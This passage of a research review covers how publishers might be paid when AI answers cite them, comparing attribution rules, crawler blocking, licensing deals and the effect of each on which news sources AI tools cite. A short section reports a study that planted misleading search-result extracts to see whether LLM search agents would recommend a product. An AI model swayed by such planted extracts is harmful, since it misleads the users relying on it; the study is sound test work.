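The blocks also reduce computing costs because the model processes a repeated fact only once. Prompts using the blocks were 54% shorter than prompts using the full articles. Mobius and colleagues claim that the answers were cheaper to produce, but do not claim that they were better.

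### A test on war news

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on questions about the war between the United States and Iran. They sampled 1,994 queries that people sent to a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026, and 1,974 of them produced an answer that cited at least one block. The retrieved articles came from 1,375 publishers and contained 64,419 distinct blocks. The average answer cited about 11 blocks.

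The researchers calculated hypothetical payments by giving every answer the same value and splitting it evenly among the cited blocks. They then calculated what share would go to "premium" publishers. These were 137 established outlets with large newsgathering operations, which the researchers had picked by hand before calculating any payments.

They made the calculation twice. The first version used the global index, which lists every publisher in the collection that carried a block. The second included only the publishers whose articles the search engine had retrieved for that question.

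| | Global index | Retrieved articles only |
|---|---|---|
| Average publishers per cited block | 22.4 | 1.23 |
| Cited blocks with only one publisher | 27.2% | 86.2% |
| Premium share under equal sharing | 41.9% | 53.8% |
| Premium share under first publication | 46.3–49.6% | 53.4–54.1% |

With the global index, the first-publication rule raises premium publishers' share of the money by about four to eight percentage points, because they are more often the first to report a fact that others repeat. The all-or-nothing rule gives them 49.6%, almost the same as the highest first-publication figure, but about a third of the money would go to different publishers under the two rules.

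The range for first publication comes from poor records of publication times. Only 33% of premium publishers' pages carried an exact time, compared with 58% of other publishers' pages. Many pages had only a date, which the crawler stored as midnight. Midnight comes before every other time that day, so a page without an exact time can look like the first report. The premium share was highest, at 49.6%, when Mobius and colleagues used the times as stored, although they say that the missing times count against premium publishers. The share was lowest, at 46.3%, when only publishers with exact times could count as first, which excluded many premium pages. The true figure probably lies between the two.

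Bad timestamps can matter much more for a single publisher. One specialised information site ranked 95th under equal sharing, with 0.19% of the money, and fourth under first publication, with 3.7%. Mobius and colleagues don't believe the site broke the stories credited to it, and suspect its recorded times are too early. If real money depended on these times, publishers would have a reason to backdate their articles.

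Equal sharing also favours opinion over reporting. An average of 35.1 publishers carried each cited news block, compared with 5.6 for each commentary block, so a newspaper that breaks a story splits the payment with many more outlets than one that comments on it. Under equal sharing, premium publishers received 38% of the money for news and 48% for commentary. Dividing the money by first publication raised those shares to 49% and 52%.

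Under the first-publication rule, 35% of the 1,103 publishers that carried at least one cited block received no payment, and the top 50 received 69% of the money, compared with 50% under equal sharing. Publishers that earn nothing have no reason to join a marketplace, and their absence would make the index less complete.

The gain for premium publishers also went entirely to American ones. Their share rose from 20.1% to 28.7%, while the share of premium publishers in other countries fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. This result may not hold elsewhere, because the articles came from a product aimed at American users and publication times may be less reliable for foreign sites.

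The researchers had no hand-checked data to measure how often the model wrongly splits or merges blocks, so they deliberately corrupted up to one in five publisher records in the index. The gap between equal sharing and first publication stayed between 7.6 and 8.1 percentage points. They spread these errors evenly, but a real system might make more mistakes with foreign-language or paywalled articles.

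When hundreds of outlets cover a fast-moving war at once, they probably repeat one another more than they would on most subjects. If only one magazine has tested a car seat, that magazine would be paid the same under equal sharing as under payment by first publication.

### Why retrieved articles are not enough

The rules give nearly the same result when only retrieved articles count, because most of the copies are not retrieved. Suppose the search engine returns publisher 2's article for fact A and publisher 4's for fact B. Equal sharing gives publisher 2 all six cents for fact A because no other retrieved article reports it. First publication also gives publisher 2 six cents because it is the earliest publisher among those retrieved, although publisher 1 broke the story.

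The all-or-nothing rule would pay publishers 2 and 4 five cents each, since neither can complete the answer alone. This split differs from those under the other rules only because the two facts have different values. In the war test, where every cited block in an answer had the same value, the premium shares under the three rules were within about one percentage point of each other.

Under a payment system based only on retrieved articles, the search engine therefore largely determines how the money is divided. In the test, such a system gave premium publishers as a group about 54% of the money, more than any of the three rules gave them with the global index, even though it cannot identify their scoops. The search engine seems to favour these publishers, and the payments reflect that. Mobius and colleagues point out that this effect could reinforce itself if publishers spend the money on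 appearing in more searches.

Their global index reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The search engine still determines which facts reach the answer, and the index covers only the articles the search engine returned for these queries, not everything published about the war. A complete index would be expensive to build and keep current, though easier for a company that already crawls the web for a search engine than for a start-up. Microsoft, which employs several of the researchers, is one such company and also runs a content marketplace.

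### Cutting the cost of the calculation

Without a prepared index, calculating a Shapley value for each retrieved document requires the system to write and grade a separate answer for every possible group of documents. With eight documents there are 255 groups, and each further document roughly doubles the number. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about $1.30 per question in fees to do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that price, dividing the ten cents for the car-seat answer would cost 13 times the sum being divided.

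Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, avoids writing all those answers. A language model splits the finished answer into key points, then scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources for a point is the highest score in the group, so a weaker source adds nothing to a group that already has a stronger one. Dividing the credit then takes only simple arithmetic.

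Suppose three sources support the recall date with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All three reach 0.3, so they split the first 0.3 equally and get 0.1 each. Two of them reach 0.6, so they split the next 0.3 and get another 0.15 each. Only one reaches 0.9, so it gets the last 0.3. The totals are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to the best score of 0.9. For m sources, the computation at this stage grows as m log m rather than doubling with each new source.

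Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public datasets, each question with six sources. Two people had marked which sources were relevant. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley needed less than 6% as much text processing as the full calculation.

Two tests measured MaxShapley's accuracy. The first compared the sources people had marked with an equal number of sources that MaxShapley gave the most credit. The score was the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 is a perfect match, and MaxShapley scored above 0.85. The second test compared its ranking of the sources with the ranking from the full calculation, on a scale from −1 to 1. MaxShapley scored above 0.5 on two of the datasets, but agreement was only moderate on the third, MS MARCO, whose documents are messier.

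These results show that MaxShapley usually finds the relevant sources, but neither test measures whether it pays them the right amounts. The full calculation is also an unreliable standard. In one case, the grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that a person would consider equivalent. MaxShapley avoids grading whole answers repeatedly, which may be why, on two of the datasets, it matched the human labels better than the full calculation did.

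Cluster Shapley, a method from work that Ye and Yoganarasimhan first posted in May 2025, saves money by grouping documents. It converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups documents whose numbers are similar. It then calculates the Shapley value of each group as if it were one document and splits that value evenly among the members. Sorting eight documents into six groups cuts the number of answers to write and grade from 255 to 63.

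The test used 48 questions about 24 Amazon products, with eight customer reviews as the sources for each answer. GPT-4o wrote the answers and graded how much useful information they covered. The table compares each method's payments with those from the full calculation. The average review was worth 1.08 points.

| Method | Average error, in points | Average percentage error | Cost relative to full calculation |
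|---|---|---|---|
| Even split among all eight reviews | 0.33 | 158% | Almost none |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | Almost none |
| Cluster Shapley with large groups | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley with small groups | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |

The even split here divides the payment for the whole answer among all the retrieved reviews, including those that contributed nothing, whereas equal sharing in the car-seat example divides the payment for each fact among the publishers that carry it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the even split highly unfair because of its 158% error, but its error in points is no larger than that of the split by relevance. The percentage is probably so high because a few reviews had values near zero, so even a small overpayment to them was a very large percentage error. Cluster Shapley with large groups is clearly more accurate than both simple methods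 on either measure, and it needs only a small fraction of the computation of the full Shapley calculation.

Both methods calculate credit from the retrieved documents alone, so neither accounts for who published a fact first or how many other sites carry it. Owners can also still gain credit by copying their own sources. If the owner of the source that scored 0.9 in the MaxShapley example published an identical copy, and the search engine retrieved both, the owner's credit would rise from 0.55 to 0.65. Under Cluster Shapley, the copy would earn the owner a second share of the group's value.

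Patel and colleagues describe a variant of MaxShapley that pays extra when several sources confirm the same point. They advise using it carefully, because copies of one report can look like independent confirmation. In the car-seat example, if each additional source raises the value of fact A by 20%, the fact's three publishers earn 2.8 cents each. When publisher 1 opens its second outlet, its total rises to 4.8 cents, a gain of two cents instead of the one cent it would gain without the bonus.

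### What Parallel has disclosed

Index, Parallel's scheme for paying sources by contribution, estimates each source's Shapley value as the agent works, according to the company's launch post (Parallel, 2026). Site owners can see which queries their content helps answer, how often agents refer to it and how unique its contribution is.

The post doesn't give a formula, an error rate or a way for outsiders to check the estimates. It also doesn't explain how Parallel values incomplete answers or repeated facts. Depending on those choices, the same Shapley formula pays publisher 1 anywhere from 0.83 cents to 6 cents in the car-seat example.

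"Unique" is also ambiguous, because Parallel might compare a source with the others that the agent read or with the whole web. In the war test, 86% of cited blocks looked unique by the narrower comparison and 27% by the wider one. A publisher that sees a high uniqueness score can't tell which comparison was used.

Like Parallel, ProRata hasn't published the details of its scoring, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan note. They see some value in keeping secret how a system finds and ranks documents, because secrecy makes manipulation harder. But Mobius and colleagues argue that publishers can't rely on a payment contract unless they can verify the records behind it. Their index could show each publisher its own blocks, who else carried them and when.

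The case for disclosure is stronger for payments. A platform can reveal which sources carried a fact and how it divides the money without revealing how its search engine ranks pages. Secrecy also does little to stop publisher 1 from opening a second outlet, because doing so requires no knowledge of the ranking system.

### How buyers can reduce what they owe

AI companies can also manipulate how the money is divided. Keating, Torp and colleagues (*FU-AUTHOR*, November 2026) examined proposals to pay authors of training data according to how strongly their work influenced the text a model generates. An independent party would measure that influence using the model and the training data. The researchers' experiment showed that a company could lower the authors' measured credit through ordinary further training, without altering their books, breaking the payment rules or knowing which measurement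 the independent party used.

Researchers trained a small model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as books whose authors were owed money and five as free. Before the manipulation, the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The strongest version of the manipulation cut their share by 62.5%, to 26 cents, under one measurement method and by 16.7% under another. The model still wrote in the authors' styles, according to another language model that judged its output.

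The strongest version also cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in the authors' books from 68% to 48%, a loss few companies would accept to save on royalties. A milder version cut the authors' share by 36% under the first method and lowered accuracy to 58%. The experiment shows that the measurements can be manipulated, but not that a company could do this in a large commercial model without much loss of accuracy.

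These findings concern credit for training, not retrieval. In the marketplace that Mobius and colleagues propose, payment depends on which blocks an answer cites and who published them, so further training can't change a publisher's credit for a cited block. But a buyer that runs its own search and keeps its own records could still steer answers towards facts it can use for free.

Equal sharing could also give the AI company an incentive to draw on more free sites. Suppose publishers 2 and 3 haven't joined the marketplace, and the company keeps their shares. It then pays six cents for the car-seat answer instead of ten, and each additional free site that repeats the recall lowers the bill further. First publication removes this incentive as long as publisher 1 is a member, because publisher 1 earns six cents for the recall however many free sites repeat it.

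## How blocking and licensing change which sources are cited

A payment rule can only divide money among sources that make it into the answer. Publishers influence which sources are included by blocking crawlers, and AI companies may influence it by signing licences. Researchers can measure blocking fairly well because robots.txt files are public. The effect of licences is harder to isolate, and many of the figures on it come from companies that sell marketing services.

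### Reputable publishers block more often

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy and political bias. They checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI crawlers, including user-driven ones such as ChatGPT-User.

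Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites' files mentioned 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while the misinformation sites' files mentioned fewer than one. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no file. Counting all working sites, with or without a valid file, about 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler.

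The gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites grew quickly. In six archived snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, the share of reputable sites that disallowed an AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, having already reached 50% by January 2024. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Some reputable publishers clearly follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, 26 of them withdrew the partial access they had given Perplexity's crawler, a month after reports that it ignored robots.txt.

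Because robots.txt is only a request, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested whether servers refuse AI crawlers. They requested each homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites vanished for ClaudeBot, which 24.8% and 25.6% of them refused, respectively. For Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the sites that refused both crawlers, nearly half of the reputable ones also disallowed both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Hosting or security companies may be refusing crawlers on behalf of owners who never wrote a rule, but the researchers didn't test this. They tested only Anthropic's crawlers, so the results don't show how often servers refuse ChatGPT.

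Two other studies confirm the gap in robots.txt. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, found that, among 9,611 news and media publishers, 47% of those with high factual ratings restricted an AI crawler, against 8% of those with low ratings. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) also found a political difference. Among 3,668 outlets, 58.0% of politically neutral ones disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The outlets still open to GPTBot are therefore more partisan as a group, as well as less accurate.

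### How much the readable web gets worse

Suppose 100 sites publish advice on child car seats, and 10 of them are unreliable. If the blocking rates of 60.0% for reliable sites and 9.1% for unreliable ones applied to every crawler, 54 reliable sites and about one unreliable site would be closed to agents. An agent could then read 36 reliable sites and nine unreliable ones, so the unreliable share would double from 10% to 20%.

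The 60.0% figure includes every site that blocks at least one of the 63 crawlers, so it overstates the loss to a given crawler. The table repeats the calculation with the rates Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found for individual crawlers.

| Rates applied | Reliable sites left | Unreliable sites left | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI crawler, robots.txt (60.0% and 9.1%) | 36 | 9 | 20% |
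| GPTBot, robots.txt (52.5% and 4.8%) | 43 | 10 | 18% |
| ChatGPT-User, robots.txt (45.3% and under 3%) | 49 | 10 | 17% |
| ClaudeBot, refused by the server (24.8% and 25.6%) | 68 | 7 | 10% |

Even 17% is too high for an agent that fetches pages through ChatGPT-User, because OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt. An agent that is refused at the rates in the last row loses a quarter of the sites, but the mix of good and bad sites among the rest stays the same.

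Reputable publishers also restrict training crawlers more often than search crawlers. Among outlets with high factual ratings, Zhu found that the share restricting an AI company's training crawler was 18 percentage points higher than the share restricting its search crawler. The difference was only four points among outlets with low ratings. Reputable publishers are therefore more available for AI answers than the training figures suggest. The gap between training and search restrictions has narrowed since July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a tool that blocks many AI crawlers with one click, whatever their purpose.

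A search engine ranks pages before agents choose among them, and many useful pages don't come from news publishers. A parent who asks about a recall may need only the regulator's notice. In the British news test described below, government websites supplied 23% of the sources, even though every query was about news. Some free sources do restrict crawlers. PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers, blocks at least one AI crawler, but Google still cites it in more than half of the AI Overviews for searches where it ranks in the top ten.

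Blocking may do more harm in training data, which isn't ranked when someone asks a question. In FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Both shares are tiny, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of blocking from that of other changes in the web over those five years.

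### Open sites are not the ones that agents cite most

AI search tools rarely cite unreliable sites, although they would cite many if openness alone determined citations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models that people compared on a public test site between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Among outlets with a quality rating, high-quality ones received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

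In the same data, 20 news sites received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 accounted for 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's. An agent's view of the news can depend heavily on which company's search tool it uses.

Yang also reports a pronounced liberal bias. The political scores come from the party registrations of people who shared each outlet's links on Twitter. Most citations went to outlets in the centre, but 14.5% of OpenAI's went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. For Google, the figures were 26.3% and 0.8%. Blocking is an unlikely cause, because right-leaning outlets are the least likely to disallow GPTBot. The bias could come from the search engines, the models or the supply of well-rated outlets on each side, but Yang's data can't separate these possibilities.

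Readers also concentrate on a few outlets, so a fair test should compare how concentrated citations are with how concentrated traffic is. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) does this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent. Four outlets with 25% each give 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 5,200.

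Carragher found that Gemini's citations were the most concentrated of the five AI systems in the main comparison. In the median country, the concentration index for Gemini's citations was 2.08 times the index for visits to the same outlets. The ratio was 1.57 for Google's AI Overviews, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.23 for Grok. The systems also tended to favour the same outlets, which were often not the most popular. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries.

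Carragher estimates that if every visit from ordinary search came through AI Overviews' citations instead, concentration in the US news market would rise by a third. That is about 3.4 times the estimated effect of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, since people click few of these links. Some of the increase is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

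### Few sites leave when they can

A publisher that blocks training crawlers may still want AI tools to cite it. Google's AI Overviews tested this in 2026. Until then, a site could stay out of them only by methods that also reduced its visits from ordinary search. In June, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withdraw without losing those visits. On 31 August, Google gave websites worldwide access to a setting that removes them from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google says using it doesn't affect a site's position in ordinary search.

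Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, found almost no sign that sites used the setting. Only site owners can see it, so Liu looked for sites that kept their search rank but disappeared from AI Overviews. The study compared about 22,000 sites that blocked at least one AI crawler with 180,000 that blocked none. A week after the change, Google still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites for which Liu had full citation records.

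Liu also followed the same sites on the same search terms until mid-November. Google's citation rate for a typical site that blocked Google-Extended, Google's control for AI training, rose 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that blocked nothing. The blocking sites had already been gaining slightly before August, so the new setting probably had little to do with the increase. But a large withdrawal would have lowered the figure.

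A site that leaves AI Overviews loses the few clicks its citations bring, and Google can replace its page with a competitor's. This also explains why a robots.txt rule against AI training is weak evidence of whether a site appears in AI Overviews. Before the change, Google cited sites that blocked Google-Extended in 40% of the Overviews for which they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked nothing. Liu's study covers only eleven weeks, and the setting applies to a whole site or directory. Publishers may behave differently when they can withdraw single pages, which the regulator requires Google to allow by March 2027.

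Blocking may hurt publishers elsewhere too. Zhao and Berman, in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), estimate that news publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. AI tools sent publishers few visitors at the time, so lost links probably don't explain the whole drop. Zhao and Berman suggest that readers may visit a newspaper less often when chatbots stop mentioning it. Liu cites a separate study by Yu-Kai Lin, in which news sites lost traffic rank after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler.

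### The BBC disappears from some tools

The BBC's case shows how blocking can affect a single large source. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (January 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of answers. Google produced AI Overviews for 61 of the queries and cited the BBC in 32 of them (52.5%).

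These differences match the BBC's access rules better than its quality, which was the same for all four tools. The BBC had tried to block AI companies, and ChatGPT appears to have complied. A publisher could opt out of Gemini without harming its search results, but at that time it could not do the same with AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports Perplexity's explanation that it respects robots.txt but also works with third-party crawlers, and that it has since changed their contracts.

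*The Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. Gemini cited it almost as often, in 53% of its answers, which a licence with OpenAI can't explain. The newspaper is free to read and covers most of the subjects in the test, and the BBC's absence left more room for it.

The IPPR test used only 100 queries, which another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote. A different set could easily move a figure such as 36% by several points but would be very unlikely to turn zero into anything like 52.5%, so the finding about the BBC is much firmer than the exact ranking of the other outlets. IPPR warns that AI tools' choice of sources can change overnight.

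### Two measurements of licensed publishers

Two marketing studies seem to disagree about whether AI tools favour publishers with licensing deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found a large advantage for OpenAI's partners, while BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that partners supply hardly any news citations. OtterlyAI sells software that tracks citations in AI answers, PressRanger sells tools for contacting journalists, and BuzzStream sells publicity software. BuzzStream advises its customers not to choose outlets based on their AI deals.

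| | OtterlyAI and PressRanger | BuzzStream |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 129.3 million citations, June 2026 | About 4 million citations, deals counted to March 2026 |
| Tools | Seven | ChatGPT and three from Google |
| Headline measure | Citations on ChatGPT per cited news page: 10.2 for OpenAI's partners, 6.9 for unlicensed publishers | OpenAI's and Google's partners' share of all news citations: 2.94% |
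| OpenAI partners' share of ChatGPT's news citations | 22.8% | 28.5% |

Citations per page and share of total citations measure different things. Suppose a tool cites 500 news pages, 10 of which belong to partners. If each partner page gets 10.2 citations and each other page gets 6.9, partners get 48% more citations per page but only 2.9% of the total.

The low share in BuzzStream's study, 2.94%, comes mainly from pooling ChatGPT with Google's tools. OpenAI's partners supplied 28.5% of the news citations on ChatGPT, while the Associated Press, Google's only confirmed partner in the count, supplied 0.77% of those on Google's tools. BuzzStream may have counted each company's partners only on that company's own tools. In that case, the two figures would average to 2.94% if ChatGPT produced about 8% of the news citations in the sample. This would also explain how seven of the ten most-cited news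 sites in the study can belong to OpenAI's partners, because the 2.94% would leave out their citations on Google's tools.

For ChatGPT alone, the studies roughly agree that OpenAI's partners supply between a fifth and a third of ChatGPT's news citations, and that their cited pages do better than those of unlicensed publishers.

Most of these citations have little to do with reporting. In the OtterlyAI data, lists of best products, buying guides and product reviews make up 58.8% of citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles make up 5.1%. Specialist publications are also cited often without licences. Across 16 US industries in August 2026, trade and niche outlets received 75.8% of news citations, and only 17.2% of those citations went to licensed publishers.

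### Whether licences cause the difference

OpenAI signed contracts mostly with large publishers, which AI tools often cite anyway. According to OtterlyAI and PressRanger, pages from OpenAI's partners have a 46% advantage across all seven tools, almost the same as on ChatGPT alone. Microsoft's Copilot favours licensed publishers whichever AI company signed them.

Differences in crawler access can also make ChatGPT appear to prefer licensed publishers. A licensed publisher normally lets the buyer's crawler in, while the publishers that block it are all unlicensed. This raises licensed publishers' share of citations even if licences have no effect on ranking. It has less effect on the average number of citations per page, because that average excludes pages ChatGPT never cites.

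The retrieval step is the likeliest place for a licence to have an effect. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 90 days of answers and reran the tools' searches. Every page that ChatGPT cited was one that its own searches had returned, in an order unlike Google's or Bing's. Retrieval explained much more of the variation in citations than the features of the pages did. A contract could help a publisher at this stage by giving the search system fuller text, or OpenAI could simply rank partners higher. The first would improve what agents can read, while the second could push better sources out of the answer. Citation counts look the same in both cases. (A model may also prefer familiar names among the pages it retrieves, which is a separate problem.)

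One comparison by OtterlyAI and PressRanger partly controls for publisher size. Publishers that signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on the other tools. If the 45% reflects their size and popularity, their remaining advantage on ChatGPT is about 46%, since 2.12 divided by 1.45 is 1.46. The equivalent advantage on Perplexity was six percentage points, and publishers that signed only with Google had none on Google's tools. These results are decent evidence that something about OpenAI's partners matters specifically on ChatGPT. However, few licensed publishers have only one contract, and OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe their findings as an association.

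The most informative evidence comes from Germany, where OpenAI's partner Axel Springer publishes *Welt* and *Bild*. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that they collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. *Welt* and *Bild* supplied about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. *Welt* ranked first on the website and 61st through the API.

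The comparison covers the same newspapers in two versions of one company's product, so the difference cannot be due only to *Welt* being larger or better than its rivals. But the website favoured well-known media in general. Public broadcasters' share of sources nearly tripled, from 12.2% through the API to 34.6% on the website, while Axel Springer's rose more than sixfold. A licence that covers the website but not the API could explain Axel Springer's larger increase, but so could a difference between the two search systems unrelated to payment.

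A later German study is consistent with this. *The new gatekeepers*, an article by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, reports that the think tank Agora asked five AI tools for current news and collected 4,811 citations. ChatGPT cited *Welt* more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited the public broadcaster Tagesschau most, Claude preferred ZDFheute and Gemini preferred Deutschlandfunk. These broadcasters are free to read, but *Welt* is a subscription newspaper, so ChatGPT's preference for it would be odd without special access.

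Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI drew suspicion from the start. *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a 2023 press report in which an unnamed source said that the publisher's content would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results. When ChatGPT search launched a year later, a journalist at Poynter (2024) found that 68 of the first 100 links came from OpenAI's partners. The sample covered one person's searches on one day, and Poynter quotes the researcher Felix Simon warning against relying on anecdotes.

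OpenAI says that ChatGPT can show extracts from "any publication that chooses to participate in our search ecosystem", in a statement quoted by the marketing company Foundation Inc. The many citations of unlicensed publishers support this. But the statement doesn't address ranking, and a search tool can include every publisher and still rank its partners higher.

Google's case suggests that licensing deals don't always lead to citations. Google announced that the Associated Press would supply a live feed to Gemini, but BuzzStream found no Gemini citations of the agency. BuzzStream attributes this to licences being mainly for training, which doesn't fit a live feed or the OpenAI contracts that expressly allow ChatGPT to display articles. Gemini may instead use the feed without linking to it, or BuzzStream's queries may not have required it.

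A convincing test would track citations of publishers before and after they sign a deal, and of similar publishers that sign none. Suppose ChatGPT cites a newspaper in 40 of every 1,000 answers before the newspaper signs with OpenAI and in 70 afterwards. If comparable newspapers rise from 40 to 55 over the same period, the estimated effect of the deal is 15 more citations per 1,000 answers, not 30. The researchers would have to check whether the newspaper opened its site to OpenAI's crawlers at the same time. They should also repeat the comparison on a tool whose owner has no contract with the newspaper, in case the newspaper had become more popular.

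The comparison group is essential because AI companies often change how they choose sources. OtterlyAI and PressRanger mention a change in ChatGPT's citations on 8 August 2026. Liu found that Google's citation rate for the large sites and search terms in the study shifted abruptly in the first week of September. Amazon's rate fell from 60% to 25%, and the rates for eBay and Home Depot fell as far, although Amazon blocks AI crawlers in a way that they don't. Anyone who had studied only Amazon might have mistaken the drop for a withdrawal by Amazon.

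No one appears to have published such a before-and-after study of a licensing deal as of early December 2026, but recent deals could be studied this way. The Indian Express Group, for example, signed with OpenAI in September, and other Indian newspapers could serve as the comparison.

### More clicks for licensed publishers

Licences seem to affect how ChatGPT displays sources, whether or not they affect which ones it chooses. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, attributes that difference partly to large feature boxes that ChatGPT shows for some partners' articles. The rate comes from TollBit and measures how often people follow a link to the publisher's site.

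In the TollBit figures given earlier, the gap between licensed and other publishers shrank from eight percentage points to one during 2025, although licensed publishers still received almost five times as many clicks per link, down from eleven times. Brookings says this advantage had "essentially evaporated" by the end of 2025, and it is right that the benefit is now small in practice, since even licensed publishers get few readers this way.

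### Whether the answers change

Nearly all of this evidence consists of link counts, but an agent could link to *The Guardian* instead of the BBC and state the same facts. This is probably what usually happens with widely reported events. In the war-news test by Mobius and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the cited facts and comments had more than one publisher, so losing one publisher would not remove them, but the rest had only one. If the only magazine to have crash-tested a car seat blocks agents, no ranking system can find its results on another site, and an agent has to answer a parent's question about the seat without them.

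The language of a question has a clearer effect on which sources are cited, and may also affect what the answer says. Carragher found that, for the same outlets, state-controlled media received 16.7% of citations when people asked in a country's own language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Carragher also cites research in which models took a more pro-government tone in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The two findings are consistent, but the tone could come from training data rather than retrieved pages.

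Asking for a wider range of sources doesn't reliably help. When Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues asked ChatGPT for diverse sources through its website, it listed 1.9 times as many sites. The additions included more partisan outlets and some propaganda sites, including one with reported links to the Russian government.

There is little evidence that blocking has made answers less accurate. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28% of answers from 11 leading models contained false information. But NewsGuard chose questions about known false claims, and the result doesn't show whether the models got their errors from sites that allow crawlers. To test whether blocking makes answers less accurate, researchers would have to ask an agent the same questions with and without the blocked sources and compare the claims in its answers.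 None of the studies of blocking or licensing described here did this.

Users may not notice if the sources get worse. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which people chose between two AI answers that both cited news. People tended to prefer longer answers, but neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on their choice.

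## How sellers and sponsors can profit from misleading an agent

Whoever pays for a source can influence what it publishes. A magazine that sells crash-test results to readers risks losing customers if the results are wrong, but one that depends on a car-seat maker's money has a reason not to criticise the seats, because it could lose that income. These incentives matter more when agents use the magazines as sources, because one page can shape the answers that thousands of parents receive.

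### When the reader pays

A paid source does best in the long run if agents find it useful and come back. But an agent must judge its first purchase by a title, an extract and a price, so the seller gains by exaggerating what the paid content contains. Suppose a site offers "independent crash tests of 40 car seats" for ten cents and delivers a table copied from the makers' brochures. It collects $1,000 from 10,000 agents, none of which has lost enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

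An agent that declines to pay has still read the extract and may repeat its claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested search results whose extracts promoted a product that the page itself did not. Agents built on 13 models recommended the product in only 1.2% of cases on average. But those agents could check the page for free, so the result may not hold for extracts of paid articles.

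### When the subject pays

Companies write their own product descriptions and pay for press releases and sponsored articles about themselves. They also pay publishers of affiliate reviews a commission when a reader buys the product. All of these sources gain from flattering the company or its products, so they can afford to offer their content for free.

Suppose agents acting for 10,000 parents each pay a magazine ten cents to read its review of a car seat. The magazine earns $1,000. If the maker earns $30 on each seat and a flattering review persuades one extra parent in a hundred to buy, that review is worth $3,000 to the maker. The maker can therefore pay the magazine more than the agents would, and the magazine can let them read the review for free.

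An agent can't just ignore such sources, because the subject often has the best information about itself. A car-seat maker knows which seats it has recalled, though it is a poor judge of whether its seats are better than a competitor's. Agents use companies' own pages heavily for commercial questions. *What Drives AI Citations?* collected answers about US home internet service between June and September 2026, using small models from OpenAI and Google. Websites of internet providers and related companies received 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's.

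### The evidence from credit ratings

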